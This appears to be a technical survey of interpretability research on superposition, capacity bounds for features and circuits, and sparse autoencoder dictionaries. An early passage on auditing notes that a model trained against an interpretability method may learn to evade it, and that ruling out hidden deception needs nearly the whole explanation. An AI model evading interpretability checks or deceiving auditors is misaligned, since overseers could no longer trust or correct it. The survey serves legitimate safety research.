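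Dennett offers a better example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbors. The rule and the starting position predict everything on the grid exactly, so any further description makes the account longer. People who study the game still talk about gliders, which are shapes of five cells that travel diagonally, and eaters, which destroy gliders, because these terms save them a great deal of work. For example, perhaps ten trillion cells could be arranged to form a computer that plays chess. Someone who knows this can often guess what the grid will do next by working out a good chess move, while applying the rule would require updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times. The guess is less reliable, since the program may play badly or stray debris may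 break the machine.

The extra vocabulary here makes the full account longer but each prediction easier. If a dictionary did the same for a language model, its size would be a minor drawback. Dennett's examples also suggest that describing something in fewer bits and predicting it with less effort are different benefits, although he treats them together.

Greenblatt saw good reasons to think that a full explanation of a network's behavior can't be much smaller than the network, so a ten-terabyte model might need a ten-terabyte manual, as long as about 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Relying on familiar human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100, or one might store it in some implicit form and write out a passage only when somebody asks for it. Sharkey found the estimate reasonable and suggested that AI systems could do most of the reading and that many uses need only a small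 part of the manual. For instance, checking a model for deception might involve explaining only 0.0001% of the network. That share of Greenblatt's manual would be as long as ten copies of *Moby-Dick*, which a small team could read.

The trouble is knowing which ten. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a certain deceptive answer can trace the latents that were active and stop there. An auditor who wants to know that the model has no other way of deceiving people needs the rest of the manual too. Similarly, reading the function that checks passwords doesn't rule out a second way to log in elsewhere in the program. Sharkey recognized that some purposes require understanding nearly everything. If developers train a model against an interpretability method, the model may learn to evade it, and he thought a method able to withstand this might require understanding well over 99.99% of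 the network.

Spot checks can miss many wrong labels. If an auditor checks the labels of 300 randomly chosen latents and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a dictionary with 16 million latents, that still allows for nearly 160,000 wrong labels. This may be good enough for a general picture of the model, but not for someone worried about one rare mechanism, because ruling out even a handful of wrong labels would mean checking a large share of the dictionary. Greenblatt agreed that having AI systems read the explanation was plausible and probably necessary. People would then have to trust those systems or find a way to check their conclusions that takes less work than reading the explanation themselves.

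Short answers alone would probably not have satisfied Friedman. He held that scientific understanding is global, meaning that it depends on how many independent facts we must accept overall, and that making one phenomenon seem natural or familiar does not provide it. A thousand correct answers that each rely on different latents would still leave us a thousand separate facts to accept. Answers that reused the same few hundred latents would come much closer to understanding in his sense, however long the full dictionary was.

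Unlike a dictionary, source code is also divided into functions that affect one another only in limited ways, so a programmer can safely ignore most of it. Nobody divided up a neural network like that, and any latent can in principle affect any latent in a later layer. Even in the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues expanded, tens of millions of connections seem to improve the predictions. A short answer about one input has to leave out most of the small effects, and somebody has to show that their combined effect is unimportant.

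## How many features can a network store, and how many can it compute?

The length of a feature-level explanation depends on how large a network the real network can simulate. Researchers have worked out that, in idealized networks, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of unrelated features it can compute grows only about as fast as its number of parameters.

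### Storing features

A layer stores a feature if some decoder can tell from the activations whether the feature is active. In a space with n dimensions, two random directions of length one overlap by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−nε²/2). M directions form about M²/2 pairs, so a set of M directions with no overlap above ε must exist whenever

M < e^(nε²/4)

For a layer of 4,096 neurons and a largest overlap of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the layer's width squares the guaranteed number, to about 780 million. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives the same growth from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. According to the paper, about log m neurons can be enough to represent m features.

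Storing features takes so little space because the activations only have to record which ones are present in one input. If ten of a million features are active, 178 bits are enough to identify them.

The width a network needs depends much more on how many features are active at the same time than on the total number of features. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k². Slower methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width roughly proportional to k.

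Some interference always remains in a linear reading. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the smallest possible amount. When m features share n dimensions and each reads itself at full strength, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(m − n) / (n(m − 1))

The three directions at 120° in a plane reach this floor exactly, since each pair overlaps by −0.5, which squares to the formula's value of 0.25. With many more features than dimensions, the floor is about 1/n and hardly depends on m. A linear reading therefore can't recover the exact strengths of all the features. It can still show which features are active, because applying a threshold between "off" and "on" can remove small errors.

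### Computing every pairwise AND

A network also has to derive new features from old ones, for example "a surname in a French text" from "French" and "surname". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this. Each of m features is either 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1 on any input. The network has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are 1.

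One neuron per pair would do, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons:

1. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features. It has a weight of 1 on each feature with probability p, and a weight of 0 otherwise.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if the subset has no active features.
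3. To read the AND of two features, a decoder averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, 1,000 features and p = 0.1. Any two features then share about 100 neurons, and any three share about ten. The table shows the average readings when features A, B and C are active and all others, including D and E, are inactive.

| AND | Correct value | Average reading | Source of the error |
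|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.1 | About 10 of the 100 neurons also contain C and output 2 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.2 | About 10 of the neurons contain B, and about 10 contain C |
| D and E | 0 | 0.03 | A few neurons contain two or more of A, B and C |

The reading for a true AND is always at least 1, so a cutoff of 0.7 gives the right answer for nearly all inputs. The layer has 50 times as many readable ANDs as neurons.

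The errors come from other active features in the same subset and are roughly proportional to p. Each pair must share enough neurons to average over, so p²n has to stay at about 100. A wider layer can therefore use a smaller p, and the error falls as 1/√n. With a million neurons and p = 0.01, the reading for "A and D" drops from 0.2 to 0.02. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of active features, the required width grows very slowly with m, as a power of log m.

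So far, each feature has had its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer has to read them from their overlapping directions before it can combine them, and one matrix can do both steps. The interference among the inputs then determines how wide the layer must be. Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a width of about √m, while their abstract gives a more conservative m^(2/3), both ignoring logarithms.

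They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases already has this property. To read the AND of two features, the decoder adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. When both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the difference is positive on average. When either feature is off, the difference averages zero. Because the layer is untrained, it is a stretch to say that it computes half a million ANDs, though a decoder can read them if it is already set up to add and subtract the right neurons.

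In a deep network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so small errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce the errors. A network of width n can then imitate a logic circuit with about n^1.5 gates at each stage, as long as few gates are active at once. The circuit can have any pattern of connections, and its depth can be any fixed power of n.

### Counting what the weights can specify

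Adler and Shavit asked what the limit is. In their version of the task, someone chooses m′ pairs of features and assigns each pair a position in the list of outputs. The parameters have to make the network compute the ANDs of exactly those pairs, in those positions, rather than the AND of every pair.

Suppose the list contains three ANDs. It can have six different orders, so the same architecture must be able to compute six different functions. If the parameters held only two bits, they would have four possible settings, and at least two of the orders would be impossible. In general, m′ outputs have m′! orders, and specifying one of them takes

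log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44 m′

bits. For a million outputs, that is 18.5 million bits. A few orders could have shorter parameter strings than this, but almost all of them need at least about this many bits. Otherwise people could use networks to beat the limits of data compression: a sender would transmit the parameters, and a receiver would run the network on every input to find out which of the m′! orders the sender had in mind.

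Adler and Shavit's argument also works for networks that are wrong on any fixed share of inputs below half. They consider only orders that differ on more than twice that share of inputs, so the receiver can identify the intended order by choosing the closest match. If the network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, a million outputs still need about 14.5 million bits. Each test input switches on exactly one of the chosen ANDs. On typical sparse inputs, by contrast, nearly every AND is 0, so a network that always output zeros would score well.

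If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. At eight bits each, the million outputs would require at least 2.3 million parameters, or one square matrix connecting 1,520 neurons to 1,520 others. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so a network with a fixed number of such layers can compute at most

O(n²/log n)

features, where O means "up to a constant factor". For 4,096 neurons, n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million. This is hundreds of times the number of neurons but nowhere near exponential in it.

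The proof makes no assumptions about how the neurons are connected, which activation function they use or whether they use superposition. It therefore also limits how far developers can shrink a network by pruning its weights or training a smaller copy, if the smaller network must still be able to learn any function in the family.

### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs with O(√m′ log m′) neurons and O(m′ log² m′) parameters. It uses only about √(log m′) times as many neurons as the lower bound requires. It has a fixed number of layers and makes no errors, provided the number of active inputs stays below a fixed limit.

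In the simplest case, each feature appears in at most one AND. Every output gets a random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call its output channel. Each of the output's two input features adds 1 to every neuron in the channel, and a bias subtracts 1. After the ReLU, the channel's neurons equal 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, apart from interference from other channels. The next step averages each channel, which reduces the interference, and writes the result to a new random set of neurons. Thresholds then remove the remaining interference. A designer can multiply the large matrices for these steps together in advance, so the finished network contains only n × n matrices.

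Hänni and colleagues instead assign each input feature a random set of neurons, so that any two features share at least one neuron. This works well for a feature that appears in many ANDs but wastes capacity on one that appears in few. Adler and Shavit therefore treat features differently depending on whether they appear in more than m′^(1/4) of the m′ outputs (about 32 of a million). They need a separate method for ANDs that combine a frequently used feature with a rarely used one.

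The network avoids errors partly by thresholding after each stage, which can set small errors to exactly zero. Borobia and colleagues contrast this with the approximately linear readings in Hänni and colleagues' deep networks, which pass their small errors on to the next layer. Those networks reach a circuit width of only about n^1.5, compared with nearly n² here.

Calculating the interference directly also gives a limit of about n². If a network only has to rearrange m stored features, so that each takes over the direction of another, every feature needs its own contribution to the weight matrix. Small errors in reading the inactive features pass through all of these contributions and add noise on the order of m log² m / n² to each neuron. Keeping this noise below a fixed level requires a width of about √m log m.

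A practical drawback of this construction is that allowing v features to be active at once requires roughly v × 2^v × log m times as many neurons. For ten active features, v × 2^v is about 10,000.

### Whole circuits in superposition

ANDs are a narrow test of what a network can compute. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) replace them with circuits, which are small neural networks that perform arbitrary tasks. They fit T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into one large network with D neurons per layer. Together the circuits have more neurons than the large network, but only z circuits are active on any input.

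The large network fits all T circuits by having each of its neurons serve several of them. Each neuron of a circuit is copied across several neurons in the large network. Averaging these copies recovers the original neuron's value as long as few of them also serve another active circuit. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of T matrices, one for each circuit.

Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of circuits that fit in a large network depends on how many weights the circuits have, not on how many neurons. They write that "there is no superposition in parameter space": although the circuits together can have many more neurons than the large network, they can't have more weights.

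A matrix with D² weights is a point in a D²-dimensional space, and each circuit's share of the matrix is a vector in that space. Features can share dimensions because only a few are active at once, but circuits can't share parameters in the same way because their weights stay in the matrix even when the circuits are inactive. The three overlapping features in the plane present the same problem when all three are active, since nobody can recover them from their sum.

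Information theory gives the same limit. Every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify. If the circuits have nothing in common, the description of the large network can't be shorter than the descriptions of all the circuits added together.

However, the original derivation was flawed because it kept the noise small within a layer but not over several layers. Linda Linsefors calculated that the noise compounds, and she and Bushnaq published a repaired construction in 2025. Since August 2025, the original post has carried a note that some of its mathematics was wrong, though not in a way that changes the main conclusions very much.

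The noise starts when the active circuits leak into neurons that belong to inactive ones, where they cause errors of about √(zd/D) relative to the signal. In the next layer, these errors pass through the weights of all the inactive circuits, and some of the result ends up in the active ones. This multiplies the errors by about √(Td/D):

√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

Td is larger than D, since otherwise superposition would be unnecessary. If the same multiplication happened at every layer, the noise would soon drown out the signal.

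The repaired construction uses the ReLU to stop this. It requires inactive circuits to stay off when they receive a small amount of noise, so a neuron that serves only inactive circuits outputs exactly zero and passes no noise on. Noise can still get through the neurons that active circuits use, but these are few, and the error in the active circuits grows only as the square root of the number of layers. The construction also limits the damage in unlucky cases by giving each circuit neuron a set of copies that shares at most one neuron with any other set.

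Keeping even the worst errors below the signal limits the number of circuits to about

T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. For a large network with D = 4,096, circuits with d = 4 and z = 10 active at once, this gives about 10,500 circuits. They have about 42,000 neurons per layer, roughly ten times as many as the large network. But each circuit has only 16 weights per layer, so all of them together have about 168,000, while the large network has 16.8 million. The circuits' weights fill only 1% of the matrix that holds them.

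These figures are optimistic. If all the constants are 1, the formula puts the typical error at 0.32 of the signal after two layers and 0.95 after ten. Putting a factor of log T back into the limit also leaves only about 1,400 circuits, with 5,800 neurons in total, which is 1.4 times as many neurons as the large network has. So there may be little room for superposition at this width, even though the formulas predict a lot of it in much wider networks.

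*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) ran into the same problem in a practical test. It set the weights of a network by hand so that the network would perform many small rotations in superposition. The repaired framework worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. Superposition also requires Td to be larger than D, so the large network had to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. Networks small enough to run on a laptop could barely meet this requirement.

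### Features that follow a rule

The counting argument limits what a network can compute when someone may choose the features arbitrarily. "All pairwise ANDs" leaves no such choice, because the phrase specifies every output. There are 499,500 outputs for 1,000 features and about 500 billion for a million features, and the same phrase describes both sets.

Adler and Shavit's appendix covers a version of the problem in which the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The parameters then only have to specify which pairs to compute. The table shows how many bits this takes for 1,000 features.

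| ANDs to compute, out of 499,500 | Bits to specify the choice | Bits per AND |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70,700 | 7.1 |
| 249,750 | 499,490 | 2.0 |
| 499,400 | 1,370 | 0.003 |
| 499,500 | 0 | 0 |

Specifying all but 100 of the ANDs takes far fewer bits than specifying 10,000 of them, because listing the exceptions is enough. When the network has to compute every AND, the counting bound disappears. The bound of m′ log m′ bits still applies if the network can also be required to produce its outputs in any order, but then most of the bits specify the order. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results may overstate the limits for tasks where order doesn't matter.

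Hänni and colleagues' single layer can exceed the limit of n²/log n because the decoder contains the information about which ANDs to read, so the layer's weights don't have to. Under either of the widths they give for inputs in superposition, the number of readable ANDs grows at least as fast as n³, while the layer has only about n² weights.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, go much further. They give each of m features a random direction in n dimensions, add up the directions of the k active features, and ask how large n must be for threshold units to read the AND of every pair from the sum. When m is far larger than k, they find that

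n ≈ 2k ln m

is enough for all the ANDs to be correct on nearly every input. Turned around, this means that m can be as large as e^(n/2k), so the capacity is exponential in the width.

The constant depends on what counts as success. If the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero, the width doubles to 4k ln m. An unusually large reading for one feature can make many ANDs wrong at once, so a few very bad cases can dominate the average. In one simulated setting, every output was correct in all 4,096 random trials, although the expected number of wrong outputs per trial was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Both widths assume the designer has chosen the best threshold. A threshold halfway between the correct readings for one and two active inputs requires four times the width. Guaranteeing correct outputs on every possible input requires a width on the order of k² ln m.

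Another of their simulations had about 1.1 trillion features, with 1,024 active at a time. The features form about 6 × 10²³ pairs. At a width of about 369,000, every AND was correct in 97% of trials. A square weight matrix of that width has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ weights, so there are trillions of readable ANDs for each weight.

This is compatible with the parameter bound because Li and colleagues count only the width of the vector that stores the features. They don't count the readout units, one for each AND, which have 369,000 weights each. A network that included these units would be vastly larger than the vector. The units are still easy to describe, because each one's weights are the sum of the directions of its two input features, and all of them use the same threshold. The directions are random, so in practice a short program could generate them too. The family contains just one task, so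 the parameters don't have to specify which task the network computes.

A deeper network needs more width, because it must store the ANDs before a later layer can use them. When 1,024 features are active, so are about 524,000 ANDs. Li and colleagues also give a formula for the width needed to store such outputs when each has its own random direction. In this example, the formula gives about 127 million dimensions, nearly 350 times the width needed to read the ANDs.

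If the later layer needs only some of the ANDs, its weights have to specify which ones. Picking an arbitrary million out of 6 × 10²³ takes about 60 million bits. The counting argument therefore applies again whenever a network uses an arbitrary selection of the features it could read.

The same distinction limits the claim that there is no superposition in parameter space. Bushnaq and Mendel's circuits are unrelated, so each needs its own description. If 10,000 circuits applied one operation to different inputs, we could describe the operation once and then list the inputs. Each circuit's weights might still take up separate room in the matrix, but that would no longer follow from the argument about information.

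A language model presumably needs some features that follow a rule and some that don't. Features for every possible pair of neighboring words would follow a rule, but no rule predicts which city is the capital of which country, so a network has to store those facts one at a time. The theory doesn't establish how much of a real model's knowledge has to be stored this way.

The bound also doesn't set a minimum size for any particular trained model. It applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family, and a single function from that family may have a much shorter description. Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument to language models. If training the same architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text with r words nearly always produced noticeably different models, the architecture's parameters would have to hold on the order of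 r log r bits. They haven't proved that shuffling has this effect.

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. For unrelated features, it is closer to an upper limit, since a network can have far more parameters than it needs. Shi and colleagues state the result more narrowly. For certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the outputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces networks that come anywhere near these limits.

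## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The networks behind these capacity results have weights that people chose by hand, and training might never find such weights. Researchers have tried to find out by training small networks on tasks with more functions to compute than neurons. So far, the outcome depends heavily on the loss function.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Dan Braun and colleagues built the most closely studied example in 2025, to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. Their network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest random values between −1 and 1. For each number x, it has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x past the neurons to the output, so the network's 50 neurons only have to produce the 100 ReLU values.

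Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so this solution has an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs about equally, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. They first reported this in a post of the same title in June 2025. In Braun's network, a fixed matrix W_E gives each input a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the transpose of W_E reads the outputs back. Random directions overlap a little, typically by about 0.03, so the residual connection delivers each x with traces of the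 other 99. The neurons also have to correct for these traces. Training them is therefore equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M = I − W_EᵀW_E is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When they used random matrices with increasingly large entries, the loss fell almost linearly at first, reached its minimum at entries of about 0.03, and then rose. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection only helped training. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing without it, and the loss immediately returned to the naive level. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that M stretches most.

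A rough calculation suggests why extra noise in the target makes the task easier. With one input active at a time, 50 neurons can produce outputs in only 50 of the 100 dimensions. Without mixing, every dimension matters equally, and the network misses half of the target whichever 50 it covers. Mixing makes the target larger in some dimensions and smaller in others, so the network can cover the larger ones. For a random symmetric M and a network that outputs nothing for negative inputs, this effect alone could lower the loss to about 0.063, with the best mixing strength at about 0.03. Both are close to the measured values.

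Bhagat and colleagues also found a simpler solution that needs no training. They split M into a product of two smaller matrices, one without negative entries, and used these as the network's weights. The resulting loss is below 0.0833 over a range of mixing strengths, but it is higher than the trained network's, and the weights are less sparse. On inputs that are active at least 20% of the time, training produced a different solution, which uses one neuron each for half of the ReLUs and a constant offset for the others. A hand-coded version of that solution does about as well as the trained networks.

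The "(probably)" in the title is fair because nobody has fully explained the trained weights. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single training runs and have no error bars.

### Punishing large errors more

In a comment on the 2025 post, Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on fitting whole circuits into one network, argued that squared error was the wrong score for this purpose because a network that computes in superposition does many things imprecisely and mainly keeps its worst errors small. He suggested a loss that penalizes outliers more.

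Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in July 2026 in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier studies. The two removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and let each input be active 2% of the time. Under squared error, the network still learned only half of the functions. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

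They measured evenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 100 functions' errors divided by their mean. The coefficient is 1 if half of the functions have no error and the other half have equal errors. Training with squared error gave 0.999. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 gave values between 0.028 and 0.046, and these varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts. So the errors were nearly even for every tested exponent above 2, not just for the fourth power.

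Evenness alone proves little, because a network that always outputs zero is also perfectly even. The comparison with other solutions matters more. On the fourth-power loss, the naive solution scores 28 times worse than the trained network, the naive solution with a constant offset scores 26 times worse, and a random network scores 56 times worse.

A calculation shows why the exponent matters so much. Suppose 100 functions share 50 neurons and one function is active, with a correct output of 1. By the formula for the least possible interference, about a tenth of that signal leaks, on average, into each of the other 99 outputs. The table adds up the errors over all outputs.

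| Strategy | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 50 functions perfectly, ignore 50 (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share neurons, return 50% of each function | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Share neurons, return 80% of each function | 0.68 | 0.006 |

In this setting, no network with 50 neurons can get a squared error below 0.50, so sharing neurons can at best do as well as not sharing them. With fourth-power error, many small leaks add almost nothing to the total, but one complete miss adds a lot. The trained network's outputs were about 81% of the correct values.

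Elhage and colleagues found superposition in toy models trained with squared error, including one that computed absolute values, but a ReLU on these models' outputs removed much of the interference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each input has large positive weights on five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and small negative weights on the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights almost exactly undo the input weights. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested.

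The network has 10,000 weights, but the codewords consist of only about 550 positions. Together with three numbers (a weight for neurons in the codeword, a weight for the others and a scale for the output), they define a network whose loss is only 13% higher. Artificial codewords with little overlap work as well as the trained ones. The network therefore has an explanation much smaller than itself, even though it very likely computes in superposition. The explanation is small partly because all 100 functions are the same, so it has to state the function only once.

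Borobia and colleagues saw the same split between the two losses in their own networks of 50 to 400 neurons. Under squared error, at least one feature always became impossible to read reliably with a linear rule once two features could be active at the same time. Under the fourth-power loss, a network with 400 neurons kept every feature readable with up to ten active at once, compared with eight for random, untrained directions. The trained networks' advantage over random ones shrank from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400, although the larger networks may have just needed longer training.

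### Dense circuits for pairwise ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the task from the theory, which is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. In the standard setup, a network with 1,000 neurons had to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time.

Hänni and colleagues' main construction sets most weights to zero, so that each neuron sees only a few inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron had a substantial weight on every input, and each weight took one of two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights on any two inputs A and B. The table shows each group's output with a bias of 0.05, ignoring other inputs.

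| Weight on A, weight on B | Neither active | Only A active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| First row plus last row, minus the middle rows, times 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A decoder averages each group and combines the averages as in the last row to get the AND. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. The networks still used this design when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own.

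Newgas's explanation is that a dense circuit has more noise in each neuron but averages over many more neurons. By his estimate, which he says is not rigorous, the variance of a reading is proportional to s²/n with dense weights and to roughly s/√n with sparse ones, where s is the number of active inputs and n the number of neurons. Dense weights therefore give less noise when s is well below √n. Hänni and colleagues chose sparse weights because these make the errors easier to bound in a proof. Weight decay, a standard part of training that penalizes large weights, also favors spreading a computation over many weights.

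Newgas trained with a form of squared error, yet his networks shared neurons, probably because he gave much more weight to the rare cases in which both inputs are active. Much like a higher exponent, this weighting penalizes a missed AND heavily and a small leak lightly.

It is less clear how much the neurons learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the decoder, the pattern of readings was similar, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The decoder, which has about 10 million weights, does most of the selecting. With ten or more inputs active, the networks often computed something like the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND.

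The evidence for computation in superposition looks weaker in tighter setups. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with a single output to decide whether any of a list of four-variable ANDs was true. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, training errors first appeared when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. In another experiment, a network with 16 neurons still used overlapping sets of neurons for only eight ANDs. So finding shared neurons in a trained network doesn't show that it computes more functions than it has neurons.

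### What is known about language models

Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next word, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, used a closely related loss to train a toy network to spread its probability evenly over a few listed words from a large vocabulary. This network also learned sparse codewords. It gives a word high probability if the listed words together switch on all the neurons in that word's codeword, so it occasionally includes a wrong word. Gibson stresses that there is no evidence that large models do this.

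Factual recall provides an indirect argument for computation in superposition. Recalling which sport a person plays means computing an AND of a first name, a surname and the word "sport". GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and plausibly stores more facts than that, so it may compute more ANDs than it has neurons. But nobody has counted how many of those facts need their own nonlinear function, and attention may do some of the computation.

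*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, June 2026) reports the most direct experiment so far. In theory, a network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference while letting real features through, so it should react more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed the activations of an early layer in six language models and measured the change near the end of the network. They summarized the result with an exponent p. At p = 2, feature directions have no special status, and higher values mean that mixtures need a larger push to have the same effect as a single feature.

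Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth had a median p of 2.30 in Gemma 2 9B, and the most active SAE latents had a median of 2.19. Random directions and other controls were close to 2. The effect is small, since an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger at p = 2.3 than at p = 2. The true effect could be larger if the directions were estimated imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately wrong.

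Even so, a model could protect its features from noise without computing more functions than it has neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also concede that the resistance to small pushes may be unrelated to error correction. In preliminary experiments, some directions with high p didn't otherwise behave like features.

Probes, which are small decoders trained on a model's activations, can't settle the question either, because they can decode ANDs even from an untrained layer.

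A decisive test would identify more functions computed by a single MLP layer than the layer has neurons, for example more than 3,072 in a layer of GPT-2 small. None of these functions could be linearly readable from the layer's input, because then the layer might only be passing them on. Changing one function's activity would have to change the model's predictions as that function implies and leave its other predictions mostly unchanged, as in the codeword swap. The layer would also have to do clearly better than both a random layer and the best layer of the same size in which functions don't share neurons. Nobody has done this for a language model. It would be easier to start with a small model trained on text containing a known list of invented facts, with more facts than the model has neurons.

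### If neurons mostly don't share

Suppose the test fails, and real networks store features in superposition but compute mostly without it. A dictionary with 32,768 latents for GPT-2 small could still be a fair list of what the residual stream stores, since many features come from the vocabulary and from earlier layers. But each MLP would compute at most 3,072 separate functions. The larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagined would then have many more features to store than the real one without having more functions to compute.

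A description of the computation could therefore be much shorter than a table of connections between dictionary latents. A table of every possible connection between 32,768 latents before an MLP and 32,768 after it has about 1.1 billion entries, while the MLP itself has 4.7 million weights. If the MLP computes only 3,072 functions, researchers could describe what switches each one on and what it then changes, and most of the table would follow from those descriptions. The functions might still be hard to find, because each could be spread over many neurons.

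## Where does a dictionary's extra size come from?

A network can't compute many more unrelated features than its parameters can specify, so a dictionary several times the size of the network must contain more than a list of what the network computes. Some of the extra size comes from repetition, some from structure in the text, and some from splitting a few variables into many entries. Once researchers also list the connections between latents, much of what they write down is noise.

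### Numbers that repeat each other

An SAE's encoder and decoder can largely repeat each other. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. This halved the memory their SAEs needed. Many later SAEs learn the two separately, which lets an encoder row point away from similar features that might activate it by mistake.

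In principle, an SAE doesn't need an encoder. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, older dictionary methods usually ran a search on every input to find the few entries that add up to it. That is too slow for language models, so SAEs use a trained encoder instead. Leaving out the encoders would reduce a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small from 604 million numbers to 302 million, which is still 2.4 times the size of the model. Transcoders' encoders can't be left out in this way, because they read one vector and the decoders write another, so neither can be worked out from the other.

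*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to shrink the encoder instead. The encoder computes two short lists of values, and each latent is the square root of the product of one value from each list, so it is active only when both values are. Two lists of ten values would give 100 latents from 20 encoder rows. On Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

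Researchers also store a dictionary's numbers more precisely than they need to, usually at 16 or 32 bits. Rounding every coordinate of a direction to one of 16 well-chosen values, which takes four bits, would change the direction by about 1% of its squared length. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 already misses about 30% of the variation in the activations, so another 1% would hardly matter. But developers also run language models with four-bit weights, and rounding both the dictionary and the model leaves the ratio of their sizes about the same.

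A more drastic test replaces the learned directions with random ones, which a computer can regenerate from a single starting number. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the decoder's 170 million numbers at random values and trained only the other parameters. With about 160 latents active, this version reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. In another version, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This version reproduced 79%. Its latents were also almost as easy for a language model to describe as those of an ordinary SAE, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 in one SAE design.

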